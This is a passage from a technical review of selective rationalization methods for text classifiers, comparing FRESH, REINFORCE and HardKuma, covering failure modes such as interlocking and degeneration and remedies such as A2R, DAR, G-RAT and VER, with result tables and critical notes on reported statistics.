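Keeping 20 per cent of every document assumes that all documents need the same share. Jain and colleagues also tried a single budget for the whole dataset. In the top-k version, each document first keeps a small share, and the rest of the budget goes to the highest-scoring words anywhere in the dataset. In the contiguous version, every document starts with a short span, and the program repeatedly adds one word to whichever span gains the most from it.

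This approach compares scores across documents, which is questionable for attention. The weights in a text add up to about 1, so the average score is about 0.1 in a ten-word text and 0.01 in a hundred-word text. Unless the program rescales the scores, short texts will get more than their share of the budget. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, point out a similar problem with fixed score thresholds, which is that scores tend to fall as sentences get longer.

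Jain and colleagues write that the two kinds of budget performed about the same, with no significant difference in a t-test. But in their results table, five of the ten comparisons for contiguous rationales have a p-value below 0.05.

| Dataset and score | Change in F1 with a dataset-wide budget | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SST, attention | −0.013 | 0.035 |
| AgNews, gradient | −0.043 | below 0.0001 |
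| AgNews, attention | −0.026 | below 0.0001 |
| Film reviews, gradient | −0.022 | 0.003 |
| Film reviews, attention | −0.023 | 0.035 |

In all five, the dataset-wide budget did worse. The full table has 20 comparisons, one of which contains only the value −1 and looks like a missing result. Chance would produce about one p-value below 0.05 among the other 19, so some of the weaker differences could be accidental, but the two for AgNews are very unlikely to be. None of the top-k comparisons shows a significant difference. The contiguous version may suffer because it lengthens its spans one word at a time and can stop before reaching a high-scoring word that lies beyond several low-scoring ones.

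### What FRESH gives up

Each attribution score describes one word, but the words in a rationale have to work together. If a reviewer calls a beer "gorgeous" and later "beautiful", both words may score highly, and the top-k rule will then keep both, though one would be enough. The recurrent selector of Lei and colleagues can learn to skip the second. The top-k rule can also drop a word the rationale needs. If "good" is selected from "not good" but "not" scores just below the cutoff, the rationale has the wrong meaning.

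Under joint training, a mask that kept "good" but dropped "not" would increase the predictor's error, so the selector would learn to include "not". In FRESH, the predictor's errors don't affect the scores or the selection rule. The predictor receives "good" without "not" and may learn to treat the word as a weaker sign of praise than it is. The scores also come from a different model, which processed each word in the context of the whole text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that FRESH can't shorten or extend a rationale after selecting it.

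The quality of the predictor therefore depends heavily on the scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained FRESH with five scoring methods. Of the two not yet introduced, scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank input. The table gives F1 scores for top-k rationales on test data from the same source as the training data, averaged over five runs.

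| Score used | SST (20% kept) | IMDB (2%) | Yelp (10%) | Amazon pantry products (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full text) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 96.9 | 70.2 |
| Scaled attention | 87.7 | 87.9 | 94.0 | 67.3 |
| DeepLift | 84.4 | 87.2 | 93.6 | 67.2 |
| Attention | 81.1 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 76.8 | 59.7 | 71.9 | 48.7 |
| Gradient times input | 76.3 | 59.8 | 70.5 | 48.6 |

On IMDB, the choice of score makes a difference of 28 points, although the selection rate is the same in every row. With scaled attention, a predictor given 2 per cent of a film review scores within about three points of one given the full text. With integrated gradients, the predictor does little better than guessing between two classes. The scores with the better mathematical motivation did worst, which supports the view of Jain and colleagues that a score can be useful for FRESH without being a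 good explanation of the support model.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested whether two measures that require only the full-text model could identify a good score before a predictor is trained on it. The measures are the rationale's sufficiency and its comprehensiveness, the latter measured by how far the prediction falls when the rationale is removed. On test data from the training domain, the rank correlation between sufficiency and the F1 of FRESH ranged from −0.11 to 0.97, depending on the dataset. With only five scores to rank, these correlations are imprecise, and only a nearly perfect one could reach significance. Still, they vary so widely that it is safer to train a predictor with each score and compare the predictors on development data.

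Another option is to improve the support model. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, train it to resist small changes to its input and to give more attention to words with high integrated gradients. For scaled attention on SST, this raised sufficiency from 0.51 to 0.68. They report that predictors trained on the resulting rationales perform about as well as a full-text model. However, training the support model takes 2.1 times as long, and its loss has four weights, which brings back some of the tuning that FRESH was meant to avoid.

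### Choosing the score and the length for each document

The attribution score that works best on average may not work best for every document, and the same is true of rationale length. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose both separately for each text. For each of six attribution scores, their method builds a candidate rationale, removes it from the text, and runs the full-text model on what remains. It keeps the candidate whose removal changes the model's output the most. To choose the length, it repeats the test for every length k up to a fixed limit, and it can choose between top-k and contiguous rationales in the same way.

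The procedure needs no training, but it takes many runs of the model. If the rationale is limited to 10 per cent of a 363-word clinical abstract, it can have 36 possible lengths, and combining these with six attribution scores and two rules gives 432 candidates. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore increased the length in steps of 2 per cent of the text, which made the search about seven times faster on long documents with little loss of quality.

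Choosing a length for each document shortened the rationales from 20 to about 16 per cent of the text on SST and AgNews, from 20 to 15 on MultiRC and from 10 to 7 on Evidence Inference. The next table compares the full procedure with the best result from any single score at a fixed length. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Comprehensiveness, best fixed choice | Comprehensiveness, chosen per document | Sufficiency, best fixed choice | Sufficiency, chosen per document |
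|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AgNews | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| MultiRC | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Comprehensiveness improved on all four datasets, partly because the program picks the candidate whose removal changes the output most, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency fell on all four, steeply on Evidence Inference. Shorter rationales explain some of the drop, but the criterion also scores repeated evidence too low. If a reviewer praises a beer's colour twice, removing one remark barely changes the prediction, so that remark looks unimportant, although it would be enough to support the prediction on its own.

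A FRESH predictor needs sufficient rationales, so the procedure may not suit it in this form. Chrysostomou and Aletras wanted to explain the full-text model, so they did not train a predictor on their rationales. They leave the search for the most sufficient rationale to future work. Choosing only the score and keeping the length fixed harmed sufficiency less, and on AgNews it raised sufficiency to 0.44, compared with 0.41 for the best fixed choice.

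One of their examples shows why a fixed length can fail. For the sentence "It's just incredibly dull", a 20 per cent limit left room only for "incredibly", which could equally describe a wonderful film. With a 40 per cent limit, the program selected "incredibly dull".

Kamp and colleagues choose the rationale's length without presetting k or running the model again. They keep a word if its score is above the sentence average and higher than the scores of both its neighbours. In the six-word example, the average is 0.167 and the rule keeps words 2, 4 and 6, if the last word only has to exceed the one before it. On sentence pairs from a language inference dataset, the rule kept an average of 4.5 words with one attribution score and 7.3 with integrated gradients, while human annotators highlighted about four.

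But a peak is always a single word, so the rule breaks up phrases. If "red-amber" scores slightly higher than "color", the rule drops "color". *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) refines the rule but still keeps only the highest score in a group of neighbouring high scores. This may be acceptable for highlighting words to a reader who can see the whole sentence, but a FRESH predictor would receive only the peaks. Kamp and colleagues judged their rule by how well different scores agreed with each other and with people, and did not test whether a predictor could learn from the words the rule keeps.

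## Why does joint training settle on bad rationales?

Joint training lets the selector learn from the predictor's errors, which FRESH does not, but this feedback can also lock both models into bad rationales. The predictor learns only from the words the selector keeps, and the selector learns to keep words from which the current predictor can tell the label. If the selector happens to favour uninformative words early on, the predictor fits those words. Better words then produce larger errors because the predictor has not learned to use them. Yu and colleagues named this problem interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021).

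### A stable pair of bad choices

Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are positive (label 1) and half are negative (label 0), and the selector must keep exactly one word or punctuation mark. It can keep an opinion word such as "gorgeous" or "murky", which indicates the correct label nine times out of ten, or the final full stop, which is unrelated to the label. A predictor fitted to opinion words outputs 0.9 or 0.1 and has an average squared error of 0.09. A predictor fitted to the full stop does best by outputting 0.5 for every review, with an error of 0.25. Each predictor must also output something for the kind of input it was not fitted to. If that output is always 0.8, the error on that input is 0.34.

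| Average squared error | Predictor fitted to opinion words | Predictor fitted to the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps the opinion word | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Selector keeps the full stop | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The best pair has an error of 0.09. But if training has reached the pair with an error of 0.25, changing only the selector or only the predictor raises the error to 0.34. Both matched pairs are Nash equilibria, meaning that changing just one of the two components can't lower the error.

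The selector can also mix the two choices. Let q be the probability that it keeps the opinion word. The expected error is 0.34 − 0.25q with the predictor fitted to opinion words and 0.25 + 0.09q with the one fitted to the full stop. Training the predictor amounts to picking whichever error is lower. As q increases from 0, this lower error rises from 0.25 to 0.274 at about q = 0.26, then falls to 0.09 at q = 1. If the selector starts with q below 0.26, the error therefore has to rise before it can fall to 0.09.

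The lowest of any number of straight lines forms a concave curve, which bulges upwards and has its low points at the ends. Yu and colleagues proved that the loss has this shape when the selector picks one sentence per text and the predictor always adapts fully to the selector. A concave loss can trap training at the worse choice, but it doesn't always do so. If the predictor could fit both inputs at once, its error would be 0.25 − 0.16q, which falls steadily as the selector moves towards the better choice. Training therefore gets trapped only if the predictor lacks the capacity to fit both inputs, or adapts too slowly because it rarely receives the better word.

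A better gradient estimate does not stop joint training from settling on bad rationales. With the predictor fitted to the full stop, the slope of the expected error with respect to q is +0.09, so following even the exact gradient moves q towards 0. HardKuma's gradients are affected by the same poor fit. Noise even helps a little, because random draws occasionally include an opinion word that the predictor can learn from, but at q = 0.05 this happens in only one review out of twenty.

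### Everything, nothing or a code

Jain et al. found that the models of Lei et al. and Bastings et al. both tended to select either the whole text or none of it, but they do not say how often. To compare these models with FRESH, they held every selection to a fixed length at test time.

In their version of the Lei model, the length penalty is zero until the mask exceeds a target length, so this penalty cannot explain the empty selections. The contiguity penalty might explain them, because it counts switches between kept and dropped words, and there are none when the mask keeps every word or no words. A predictor that receives no text can only learn the average label. Adding a word in the middle of the text then adds two switches without lowering the error.

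*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes another cause of empty selections, which Yu and colleagues encountered on AskUbuntu. Early in training, almost every word had a selection probability below 0.5. Random sampling still selected some words, but the test-time rule, which takes the more probable option for each word, selected none. The development set score therefore stayed the same and could not show whether the predictor was already overfitting.

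Yu and colleagues introduced the term degeneration for selections that convey the label through trivial features such as punctuation or position. For example, a selector that can predict the label could keep only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor could then recover the label from the word's position alone. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of selecting a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. Unlike the full stop in the two-by-two example, such a code can match the accuracy of the full text, so the training objective does not penalise it.

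Yu and colleagues tested the Lei model for this behaviour by training it on the parts of beer reviews that discuss appearance. The model mostly kept colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow", and its accuracy was 76.4 per cent, against 82.3 for a model that read everything. They suspect that the selector used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one, since most of these passages begin with the colour. The evidence is only suggestive, because a colour can also be a real reason for a low rating.

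Their remedy is the third network of 3PLAYER, the complement predictor, which works from the unselected words. The selector incurs an extra loss of

max(0, L_p − L_c + h)

where L_p is the loss of the ordinary predictor, L_c that of the complement predictor and h a margin. The extra loss disappears only when the unselected words predict the label worse than the rationale by at least h. If the rationale is a code, the informative words are still in the rest of the text, so L_c is low and the selector pays the penalty.

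They also tested a selector that receives a label predicted from the full text by a separate classifier, so the selector can easily pass the label on. In the table, the precision column and the first accuracy column come from complete reviews with 10 per cent of the words selected. The last two columns come from the passages about appearance.

| Selector | Accuracy, complete reviews (%) | Precision (%) | Accuracy, appearance passages (%) | Accuracy from unselected words (%) |
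|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei design | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Lei design with complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Given the predicted label | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Given the predicted label, with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Giving the selector a label raised accuracy to nearly the 87.6 per cent achieved with the full text, but lowered precision by 18 points. On the appearance passages, the unselected words predicted the label almost as well as the rationale did, so the selector had not selected most of the evidence. Adding the complement predictor restored the precision and lowered accuracy by about one point. Adding it to the original design changed little at this selection rate, but raised recall from 80.0 to 85.2 per cent when the selector chose 20 per cent of the words.

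Chang and colleagues discourage codes by making selectors compete. For each class, one selector picks words from texts of that class, another picks words from texts of the other class, and a discriminator learns to tell the two selections apart. A comma doesn't help distinguish them because the other selector can also pick one from its own texts. A word such as "gorgeous" is harder to match because negative reviews seldom contain it. Their proof that this method selects informative words assumes that words occur independently of each other within a class.

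### Interlocking in beer reviews

In a 2021 study, Yu and colleagues tested for interlocking directly by creating conditions meant to cause it. They trained the predictor for 10, 15 or 20 epochs on only the first sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance, and then began joint training on the aroma or palate label. For these aspects, the first sentence contains the annotated rationale in at most 0.5 per cent of the test reviews. The table gives the F1 score for agreement with human annotations.

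| First-sentence epochs | Aroma, Lei design | Aroma, A2R | Palate, Lei design | Palate, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| 15 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After 20 epochs, the Lei design chose the first sentence in every palate test review. Its accuracy was still 75.6 per cent, because reviewers who praise a beer's look often praise its feel in the mouth too.

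Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called A2R (attention-to-rationale), which adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, with each part weighted by the selector's probabilities. The selector learns from this predictor's error and from the gap between the two predictors' outputs. Parts of the text with a small weight still contribute to training, so the second predictor can learn to use them before the selector settles on which parts to select. At test time, A2R drops the second predictor, so the prediction depends only on the selected text.

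A2R did not recover from the hardest palate setting. Yu and colleagues repeated that run without the term tying the two predictors together, so that soft attention determined the selection, and the F1 score was still only 2.2. They suspect that the long pretraining had saturated the predictor, leaving its gradients too small to change it. Interlocking may therefore not explain all of the damage in this test.

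Milder interlocking also appeared in ordinary training. During the first seven epochs on aroma or palate, the Lei design selected the sentence with the overall verdict in more than 20 per cent of reviews. A2R raised the final F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. It made almost no difference for appearance (72.9 against 72.8), where Yu and colleagues saw no serious interlocking.

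### Why the predictor undervalues better words

Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (2025), split the predictor's expected loss into two parts. For a rationale Z and a label Y,

cross-entropy = H(Y | Z) + KL

The entropy H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains even for the best possible predictor reading Z. The KL divergence measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones for that rationale. The selector should minimise the entropy, but its feedback is the sum of the two terms. Squared error splits in the same way. In the two-by-two example, the opinion word's error of 0.34 consists of 0.09 that no predictor could avoid and 0.25 that comes from poor fit. The full stop's error of 0.25 is all unavoidable, but because the total is lower, the feedback favours the full stop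 even though it is worthless as a rationale.

Their measurements on beer appearance suggest how the poor fit arises. After about 100 epochs, an update changed the mask by only about two words per review, so the predictor was repeatedly training on nearly the same fragments. Its training accuracy continued to rise, but its validation accuracy and the quality of the rationales did not. On some hotel datasets, the trained predictor was less accurate with the human-annotated rationales than with the selector's own choices. Liu, Deng and colleagues attribute this to poor fit, assuming that the annotated words are the most informative. They trained the plain model with Gumbel-softmax, whereas Yu and colleagues used a policy gradient, so the problem is not confined to one estimator.

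In 2023, Liu and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, had found a more extreme mismatch on hotel service, where a predictor that classified its rationales well called almost every complete review negative. With BERT as both selector and predictor on beer appearance, plain joint training reached 92.1 per cent accuracy, but the precision of its rationales was only 22.1 per cent. Randomly chosen words would score about 18 per cent, because people annotated roughly that share of the words. High accuracy therefore does not show that the selector has found sensible words.

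### Remedies that give the predictor a wider view

To reduce the mismatch, a method called FR makes the selector and the predictor share an encoder, so the full text also shapes the predictor's representation. A later method gives the two models different learning rates for the same purpose.

Another approach is to test the rationale with a model already trained on the full text. DAR, proposed by Liu and colleagues in 2023, trains a classifier on complete texts, freezes it, and adds its error on the rationale to the selector's loss. In one of their examples, the selector keeps a dash in negative reviews. The ordinary predictor can learn to treat the dash as a sign of a negative review, but the frozen classifier cannot adapt to it. DAR reached an F1 score of 66.6 on beer palate, compared with 58.0 for A2R, and raised F1 from 20.5 to 72.8 in the BERT test. Because the frozen classifier is trained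 only on complete texts but applied to short fragments, its predictions may be unreliable for some good rationales.

Hu and Yu (2024), in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, use a full-text model to guide the selector and predictor. Their method, G-RAT, trains all three together. The guidance model gives each word an attention weight, with random noise added during the calculation to make it harder for the selector to signal the label through word positions. The program divides each weight by the average and caps the result at 1, so a word with half the average weight gets a target of 0.5 and any word above the average gets 1. One loss term pulls the selector's probabilities towards these targets.

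Another term pulls the predictor's output towards that of the guidance model. This helps only once the guidance model has learned the task, so a coefficient falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training, shifting the emphasis from guiding the selector to guiding the predictor. The guidance model is not used at test time.

Hu and Yu repeated the test with a predictor pretrained on first sentences and added a test that starts from a damaged selector. Liu and colleagues had run a similar test, training the selector to keep the first word of a review for one class and drop it for the other. In the table, a higher skew means a more damaged selector.

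| F1 score | Lei design | FR | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor skewed for 20 epochs, smell | 11.0 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Predictor skewed for 20 epochs, palate | 0.6 | 52.9 | 59.0 |
| Selector skew 65, smell | 45.9 | 42.8 | 73.6 |
| Selector skew 65, palate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 59.6 |
| Selector skew 75, smell | 1.9 | 1.8 | 58.5 |
| Selector skew 75, palate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The shared encoder largely repairs a badly trained predictor but doesn't help once the selector has learned a code. G-RAT handles both problems up to a point, but it also fails on palate at skew 75. All three models still predicted the palate label with more than 80 per cent accuracy in that setting. These tests start training from artificially bad states, so they measure how well a method recovers from such a state but not how often ordinary training reaches one.

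Liu, Deng and colleagues expose the predictor to a wider range of candidate rationales without adding a second model. They first tried training the predictor on random masks, so that it would judge all candidates equally well. After 300 epochs they froze the predictor and trained the selector for another 300, but the selector did not learn to select good rationales. More than 80 per cent of the words in a review are irrelevant to its appearance rating, so random fragments contain too little signal.

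During training, their method, VER, drops each selected word with probability p and replaces the dropped words with the same number of randomly chosen unselected ones. If the selector keeps 22 words of a 145-word review and p is 0.3, VER replaces 6.6 words on average. The predictor learns to judge rationales close to the current one, so the selector gets fairer feedback when it moves to one of them. This relies on the assumption that a better rationale is only a few words away. VER leaves the networks unchanged and adds only the setting p.

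| F1 score | Joint training alone | Best competing method | VER, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| Beer palate | 51.2 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Hotel location | 52.6 | 53.1 | 56.1 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.0 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 38.3 |

Liu, Deng and colleagues report gains of up to 6.6 per cent. That figure is the difference in F1 points on beer palate between VER and NIR, a method that replaces words in the rationale with others from the vocabulary. On the same dataset, VER scores 8.7 points higher than joint training alone and 4.1 higher than A2I, its strongest competitor there. VER's palate scores had a standard deviation of 4.7 between runs, so its advantage over A2I is uncertain. The gain on beer appearance is more convincing, since the standard deviations there are about 1.5. The comparison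 does not include DAR or G-RAT, and selection rates differ between the studies, so we cannot tell from the published scores which remedy is best.

### When the objective prefers the wrong words

In interlocking, better words would lower the loss if the predictor learned to use them. A spurious correlation is a different problem, because the wrong words predict the label better than the right ones within the permitted length. Suppose that remarks about aroma point to the right appearance label in 95 per cent of reviews, and remarks about appearance in only 90 per cent. With a well-fitted predictor, the squared errors are 0.048 and 0.09. Even an exhaustive search with a perfect predictor would select the remarks about aroma, because the training objective rewards only information about the label.

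The two faults can look identical in a finished model. To tell them apart, one can train a fresh predictor on each of the two selections and compare the predictors' errors on new reviews from the same source. If the words about appearance now give the lower error, joint training was trapped, but if the words about aroma still do, the objective is at fault.

Yu and colleagues tested for the trap in 2021, in an experiment that resembles a test of spurious correlation. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, chosen to match the label in 70, 75 or 80 per cent of cases. The relevant sentences predict the label better than that, so the objective still favours them. If the punctuation had matched the label in 95 per cent of reviews, even a method that escaped the trap could reasonably have selected it. At 80 per cent, the Lei design still selected the first sentence in nearly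 every review, with an F1 of 3.4 for aroma and 0.6 for palate, while A2R reached 53.2 and 43.5.

Correcting a spurious correlation requires changing the data or the objective. Lei and colleagues changed the data by filtering out reviews with closely correlated ratings. *Invariant Rationalization* changes the objective to select words whose relation to the label stays the same across different parts of the data. VER does neither, and Liu, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it accounts only for correlation, not causation.

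FRESH avoids interlocking because it trains in stages. Its support model reads the full text, so no selector can remove the better words before the model sees them. But the support model learns from the same labels as any other classifier. If aroma predicts the appearance rating, the support model is likely to rely on it. The attribution scores may then rank words about aroma highly, in which case the new predictor will learn from those words. The same problem can arise with DAR and G-RAT, which also depend on a model trained on the full text.

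## Which of the three did best when compared directly?

In 2020, Jain and colleagues trained all three methods on the same five datasets. FRESH, their own method, predicted best on four of them and came within a point of the best on the fifth. Lei and colleagues' REINFORCE model came second overall, and the HardKuma model came last. FRESH's lead was large on some datasets and very small on others, and the comparison put the two joint models at a disadvantage in several ways.

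### Five datasets at fixed lengths

Every network in the comparison was BERT or a closely related model, and every method had to keep the same share of each text. The number of words kept varies widely.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Texts | Average words | Share kept (%) | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Whether a sentence is positive or negative | 9,613 | 17 | 20 | 3 |
| AgNews | The topic of a news item | 127,600 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
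| Evidence Inference | The effect of a treatment in a clinical trial | 7,193 | 349 | 10 | 35 |
| Film reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 1,999 | 728 | 30 | 218 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 32,091 | 297 | 20 | 59 |

The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Jain and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. They tested every method with scattered words (top-k) and with a single span. They also tested FRESH with two attribution scores, gradients and attention. The table gives each method's best average on each dataset.

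| Macro-F1 | SST | AgNews | Evidence Inference | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| FRESH | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| REINFORCE | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| HardKuma | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | not reported | 0.44 |

Jain and colleagues describe FRESH as performing nearly as well as the full text. That is accurate for film reviews and MultiRC, where it loses one point, but overstates its performance on SST, where it loses nine. Three words are often too few to convey the sentiment of a sentence, especially if they leave out a "not".

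REINFORCE did best on AgNews and had its largest deficit on Evidence Inference. A likely reason is that news articles spread their evidence more widely than clinical abstracts do. A football report mentions its topic in many words, such as "striker", "league" and "goal", so a selector can succeed without finding any particular one. A clinical abstract may report the effect of one treatment on one outcome in a single sentence, which the selector has to find among 349 words. REINFORCE also improved greatly on Evidence Inference when it was trained with human annotations. This suggests that its low score came mainly from failing to find the right words, since the predictor could use better words when it received them.

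Comparing each method's best variant favours FRESH a little, because FRESH has four variants and each joint method has two. If FRESH always uses attention scores and the top-k rule, its results are 0.81, 0.91, 0.66, 0.94 and 0.63. It still leads REINFORCE clearly on SST, Evidence Inference and film reviews, but falls one point behind on MultiRC, so its narrow win there depends on the gradient scores. A user could try both types of score and choose between them on development data.

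### Differences between seeds

The averages hide large differences between runs. The next table gives the lowest and highest scores over the five seeds, for the same variants as before. (Two variants of FRESH tie on film reviews, and the range is for attention with top-k.)

| Lowest and highest macro-F1 | SST | AgNews | Evidence Inference | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | 0.80–0.82 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.66–0.67 |
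| REINFORCE | 0.47–0.84 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.45–0.56 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.61–0.65 |
| HardKuma | 0.58–0.62 | 0.18–0.78 | 0.38–0.60 | not reported | 0.30–0.55 |

On SST, the best REINFORCE run scored 0.84, higher than any FRESH run, while the worst scored 0.47, about the same as guessing between two classes. Joint training can find three words that predict the label well, but not reliably. Training several times and keeping the run that does best on development data might give a much better model than the average run, which scored 0.74.

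On Evidence Inference, film reviews and MultiRC, the worst FRESH run outperformed the best REINFORCE run, so FRESH's lead on these datasets probably doesn't come from lucky seeds. But FRESH was less steady on Evidence Inference, where its runs differed by 14 points, compared with 11 for REINFORCE. Gradient scores would have been a safer choice on that dataset, averaging 0.67 with a range of 0.62 to 0.68.

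One result for HardKuma cannot be correct as described. The stated mean on AgNews is 0.77, with a lowest run of 0.18 and a highest of 0.78. If one of five runs scored 0.18 and the other four all scored 0.78, the mean would be

(0.18 + 4 × 0.78) / 5 = 0.66

The top-k variant has the same problem. Its stated mean is 0.72, but runs ranging from 0.19 to 0.80 can average at most 0.68. Both stated means could be medians, in which case one or two runs collapsed and the others did reasonably well.

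Two other entries are inconsistent. The full-text model has a reported mean of 0.73 on Evidence Inference, but its range of 0.73 to 0.78 would require a mean of about 0.74 or more. FRESH with attention and a single span has a reported mean of 0.63 on MultiRC, which is outside its range of 0.60 to 0.62, so that entry cannot be a median either. *Interpreting Neural Networks for and with Natural Language* (Wiegreffe, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors, reprints the table and again describes the figures as means with minimum and maximum.

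These inconsistencies do not change the order of the methods, because the best HardKuma run on AgNews, in either variant, scored 0.80 and the worst REINFORCE run scored 0.85. But the inconsistencies do mean that 0.77 probably overstates HardKuma's average performance.

### Handicaps of the joint models

Both joint models tended to degenerate, so at test time Jain and colleagues cut or extended each selected rationale to the required length before the predictor read it. FRESH needed no adjustment because its predictor was trained on rationales of exactly that length.

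If a joint selector keeps entire MultiRC passages during training, its predictor learns from texts of about 297 words but must classify 59-word fragments at test time. A low score may then mean that the selector chose badly or that the predictor never learned to classify fragments. The choice of words may be poor too, because a selector that keeps everything gets little training in ranking them. Training a new predictor on the shortened selections, as FRESH does, would separate the two causes.

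Some correction was necessary, however, because without the cut a model that kept all the text could have scored close to the full-text model without producing a rationale. The handicap arises partly because the joint models failed to select.

The comparison also required every text in a dataset to keep the same share. This removes an advantage of joint training, which can give a difficult text a longer rationale than an easy one. HardKuma's target selection rate, for example, applies to the average over many texts, so a selector can meet it while keeping 5 per cent of one review and 20 per cent of another.

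Jain and colleagues also tuned the models unequally, running 20 hyperparameter trials for the REINFORCE model and none for HardKuma, which they thought did not need a search. Guerreiro and Martins later found that HardKuma needed careful tuning on each dataset, so poor settings may explain some of its deficit.

### Why the two joint methods changed places

In the experiments of Bastings and colleagues, HardKuma outperformed REINFORCE on both SST and beer reviews. But in the 2020 comparison, REINFORCE led by 14 points on SST and 20 on MultiRC. It led by only three points on Evidence Inference, where the two methods' scores overlap across runs.

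The change of network probably accounts for much of this. For SST, Bastings and colleagues used LSTMs with 150 hidden units, which they trained from scratch on top of fixed word vectors. An LSTM trained with HardKuma's zero vectors from the first update can learn to ignore them. BERT learned its weights from ordinary text, in which such zeros never occur. It also computes its new vectors from averages over every position in the text, and at a selection rate of 20 per cent, four out of five of those positions are blank.

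A fully trainable BERT might adapt to the blanks. But Jain and colleagues updated only the top two layers, so the lower layers had to process the blanks with weights learned from complete sentences. Jain and colleagues suspected this problem. REINFORCE can avoid it because a mask of zeros and ones lets the program delete the dropped words and give BERT a shorter text. HardKuma has to multiply the vectors by the mask values because its gradients pass through that multiplication.

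The rule for choosing words at test time may matter nearly as much. Jain and colleagues replaced HardKuma's original rule with a fixed rationale length, but Guerreiro and Martins found the original rule critical to HardKuma's performance. When they kept it, the two joint methods predicted about equally well on IMDB and beer reviews.

Bastings and colleagues also tuned the methods more evenly in the earlier study. In the beer experiment, they tried three length penalties for REINFORCE and four contiguity weights for HardKuma.

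The tasks also differed, although both are called SST. Bastings and colleagues predicted five classes and reported test accuracy for models that kept about 40 per cent of the words. Jain and colleagues removed the neutral sentences, predicted two classes and kept 20 per cent. The shorter rationales are unlikely to explain the reversal, because HardKuma outperformed REINFORCE at every selection rate on the five-class task, and its advantage on beer reviews was largest when it kept little text.

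Because the network, test-time rule, tuning and task all changed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It is good evidence that HardKuma works poorly when added to a partly frozen BERT without tuning, but weak evidence that REINFORCE generally trains selectors better. The comparison also measures only predictions, so it doesn't contradict the finding that HardKuma chose more precise words in beer reviews.

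### Could people use the rationales?

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the label from a rationale alone. They used film reviews and MultiRC, for which human annotations exist, and left out Evidence Inference because it requires medical expertise. They compared FRESH with the REINFORCE model but did not include HardKuma.

For each task, three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw each rationale for 100 test texts. They chose a label and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and how easy the text was to read from 1 to 5. The majority label counted as the answer. Random selections of the same length and rationales marked by human annotators served as comparisons.

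| Rationale | Film: accuracy | Film: confidence | Film: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: confidence | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 0.99 | 3.44 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| FRESH, one span | 0.92 | 3.31 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| REINFORCE, one span | 0.88 | 3.39 | 4.17 | 0.57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| Random, one span | 0.84 | 3.18 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
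| FRESH, scattered words | 0.87 | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| REINFORCE, scattered words | 0.84 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 0.66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| Random, scattered words | 0.65 | 2.09 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |

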